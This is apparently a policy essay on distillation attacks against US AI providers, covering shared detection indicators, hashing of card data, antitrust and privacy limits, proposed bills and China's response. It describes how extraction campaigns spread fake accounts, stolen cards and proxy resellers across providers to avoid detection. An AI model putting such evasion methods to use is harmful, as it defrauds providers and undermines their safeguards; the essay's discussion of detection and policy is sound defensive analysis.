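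The same essay calls for Congress to make cloud providers verify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. Such checks would help if they covered aggregators and platforms that resell models, because developers often can't see who those companies' customers are. A rule limited to companies that rent out servers would miss most transfer stations, which need accounts with a model provider more than chips.

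### What companies can share

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their campaigns over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any one of them. Suppose one payment card is used to pay for four accounts at each of five AI companies. Each company would see only four accounts, which could belong to a family, but if the companies shared their records they would see 20 accounts on one card.

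| Indicator | What a match can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as email domains and sign-up times | Accounts from one merchant | Companies and universities also register people in batches |
| Payment details, such as cards and cryptocurrency wallets | A common buyer or supplier | The real owner of a stolen card is a victim |
| Network details, such as proxy addresses | Accounts behind one station | Innocent people may use the address next week |
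| Repeated prompt templates | One collection project on several services | Popular software sends identical text for everyone |

In a useful report, the company would also state when it saw the indicator, how confident it is and when the entry should expire. If the company later finds a mistake, it has to tell everyone who received the report. Otherwise an honest customer could win an appeal at one provider but stay banned at others.

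Companies can compare some details without revealing them, but ordinary hashing, which turns a number into a fixed code, protects card numbers poorly. The first six or eight digits of a 16-digit card number identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit. If the issuer is known, a computer can quickly try all the remaining possibilities, of which there are at most a billion. A hash that also depends on a secret key is safer, as long as the key doesn't leak.

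### What competition and privacy law allow

AI developers are rivals, so they worry that sharing information could breach competition law. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has done some coordination, but cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies still shared only limited information on distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

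Just Security expects, with good reason, that narrow sharing of security information would survive an antitrust challenge. In 2014 the US competition agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Sharing a list of proxy addresses doesn't reveal a company's future prices to its rivals. An agreement among companies to refuse service to a particular startup is much riskier, because it could amount to a boycott. Companies should therefore share the evidence but decide independently whom to ban.

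Congress gave companies stronger protection for sharing threat information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that protection may not cover distillation. The act does not count conduct as a threat if it only breaks consumer terms of service. Stolen keys should qualify, but a subscriber training a model on Claude's answers might not. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a company that wants to rely on it would need to check whether Congress renewed it.

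A bipartisan bill would let AI developers share threat information and coordinate their responses, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides). H.R. 8283 would instead create a voluntary, confidential channel to the Commerce Department. A separate bill would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The first bill would do the most to resolve the companies' doubts about talking to one another.

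Privacy law makes prompts much harder to share than network or email addresses. The US Stored Communications Act restricts some online services from disclosing the contents of customers' messages, with an exception for protecting the service's property. Courts have had little chance to decide how the Act applies to chatbots. In Europe, network and email addresses are often personal data, so a provider needs a legal basis for sharing them and should send no more than the recipient needs. Sharing a description of a prompt template is usually safer than sharing the conversations in which it appeared.

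Companies and agencies already share some intelligence. Anthropic's February attributions drew partly on other companies' reports, and the agencies' September advisory shared information publicly. But the advisory lists models and skills, which banks and cloud platforms can't search for in their records. A private annex with dates, wallets and network addresses would be more useful to them.

### China's response

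China has threatened to retaliate. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) carried a warning in July. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had promised "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. China's means of retaliation include a 2021 law against foreign sanctions and its control of many rare-earth exports. If the United States imposes sanctions, retaliation could therefore hurt American companies that have nothing to do with AI.

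China has also acted against a domestic reseller. Wallstreetcn reports that the station operator detained in Shanghai in May was released on bail after 37 days, normally the longest Chinese police can hold someone before prosecutors approve an arrest. The timing suggests that prosecutors did not approve an arrest, though the investigation could continue.

The article doesn't name a charge. It compares the business to selling an unlicensed VPN, a service that lets people reach blocked foreign websites, and Chinese courts have convicted VPN sellers. On this view, the operator's offence was giving Chinese users a route to foreign AI, and the harm to OpenAI or Anthropic was irrelevant. Police might therefore close stations that serve students but ignore a laboratory with its own overseas accounts. One case doesn't establish a policy, but an American provider shouldn't assume that Chinese police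 are protecting its interests.

### Whether distillation justifies trade restrictions

Supporters of sanctions argue that distillation undermines US chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole that lets China copy closed US models instead of training its own. The argument is reasonable, because a laboratory that buys worked solutions gets some of the benefit of the teacher model's computing without needing the chips.

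A developer that obtains another model's outputs still needs chips to train on them, particularly for reinforcement learning. Recent reporting suggests that access to outputs and access to chips both matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu has missed its schedule for GLM-5.5, which one person familiar with the matter blamed partly on better safeguards against distillation. It also reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts come from unnamed people, and AI projects often run late for other reasons. If they are right, providers' own defences are already having some of the effect that supporters of sanctions want.

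Safety is the other main argument for sanctions. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns of missing safeguards and military use. Hacking tests of Kimi showed that the danger is real. But sanctions for copying would not apply to an equally dangerous model built without copying. Safety tests before release would cover both kinds of model, although the US government could not easily impose them on a Chinese company.

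Critics reply that AI companies themselves trained on other people's work. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Reddit sued Anthropic the same year, alleging that it had collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms. In a report on the White House's accusation against Moonshot, Johnson calls the ownership of data in AI systems a fraught question.

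The companies can answer that using false identities and stolen cards is wrong whatever they did themselves. That answer is sufficient for fraud, but much weaker against a customer who paid honestly and broke only the terms. If a website's terms don't stop an AI company from training on its pages, the company needs a good reason why its own terms should stop someone from training on its model's answers. The best available reason is that the distiller agreed to the terms to get an account, whereas a company that crawls a website may never have agreed to anything. That reason would not help in a case like Reddit's if the company knew the rules and ignored them.

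Another objection is that the accusations are lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain if Washington restricted cheaper rivals, and they hold most of the evidence. Reuters found support for some of their claims in Chinese documents, but the companies' interest makes independent checking important. 何 reports criticism that the public list in H.R. 8283 could rely too heavily on companies' disclosures, and a proposal that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each name. That proposal seems modest given the errors in the September advisory.

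Critics also fear the bill could harm research and open models. Under the bill as introduced, breaking terms that forbid training on outputs can be enough to count as an extraction attack, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms. The definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who conducts such an attack, whatever their country. A Dutch doctoral student who trained a small model on Claude's answers to test a watermark could qualify as an entity of concern. Officials probably would not pursue the student, but a cautious university might stop the project anyway.

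Just Security warns that if the president froze a Chinese laboratory's assets, US firms that had built products on its open-weight models would also be unsure whether they could continue. It recommends exemptions and time to adjust. It prefers to leave sanctions to the president's discretion, because a threat that the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to stop. The *China syndrome* essay argues that this discretion is a weakness, and the order on Mythos and Fable, which lasted 18 days, shows how quickly a policy can change.

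The critics cited by 何 want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It would then cover the campaigns with thousands of false accounts, but not the student. It also wouldn't cover a large company that distilled a model openly under its own name, so the provider would have to sue for breach of contract. This limit is reasonable because a provider can warn, refuse or sue an openly named customer without the government's help.
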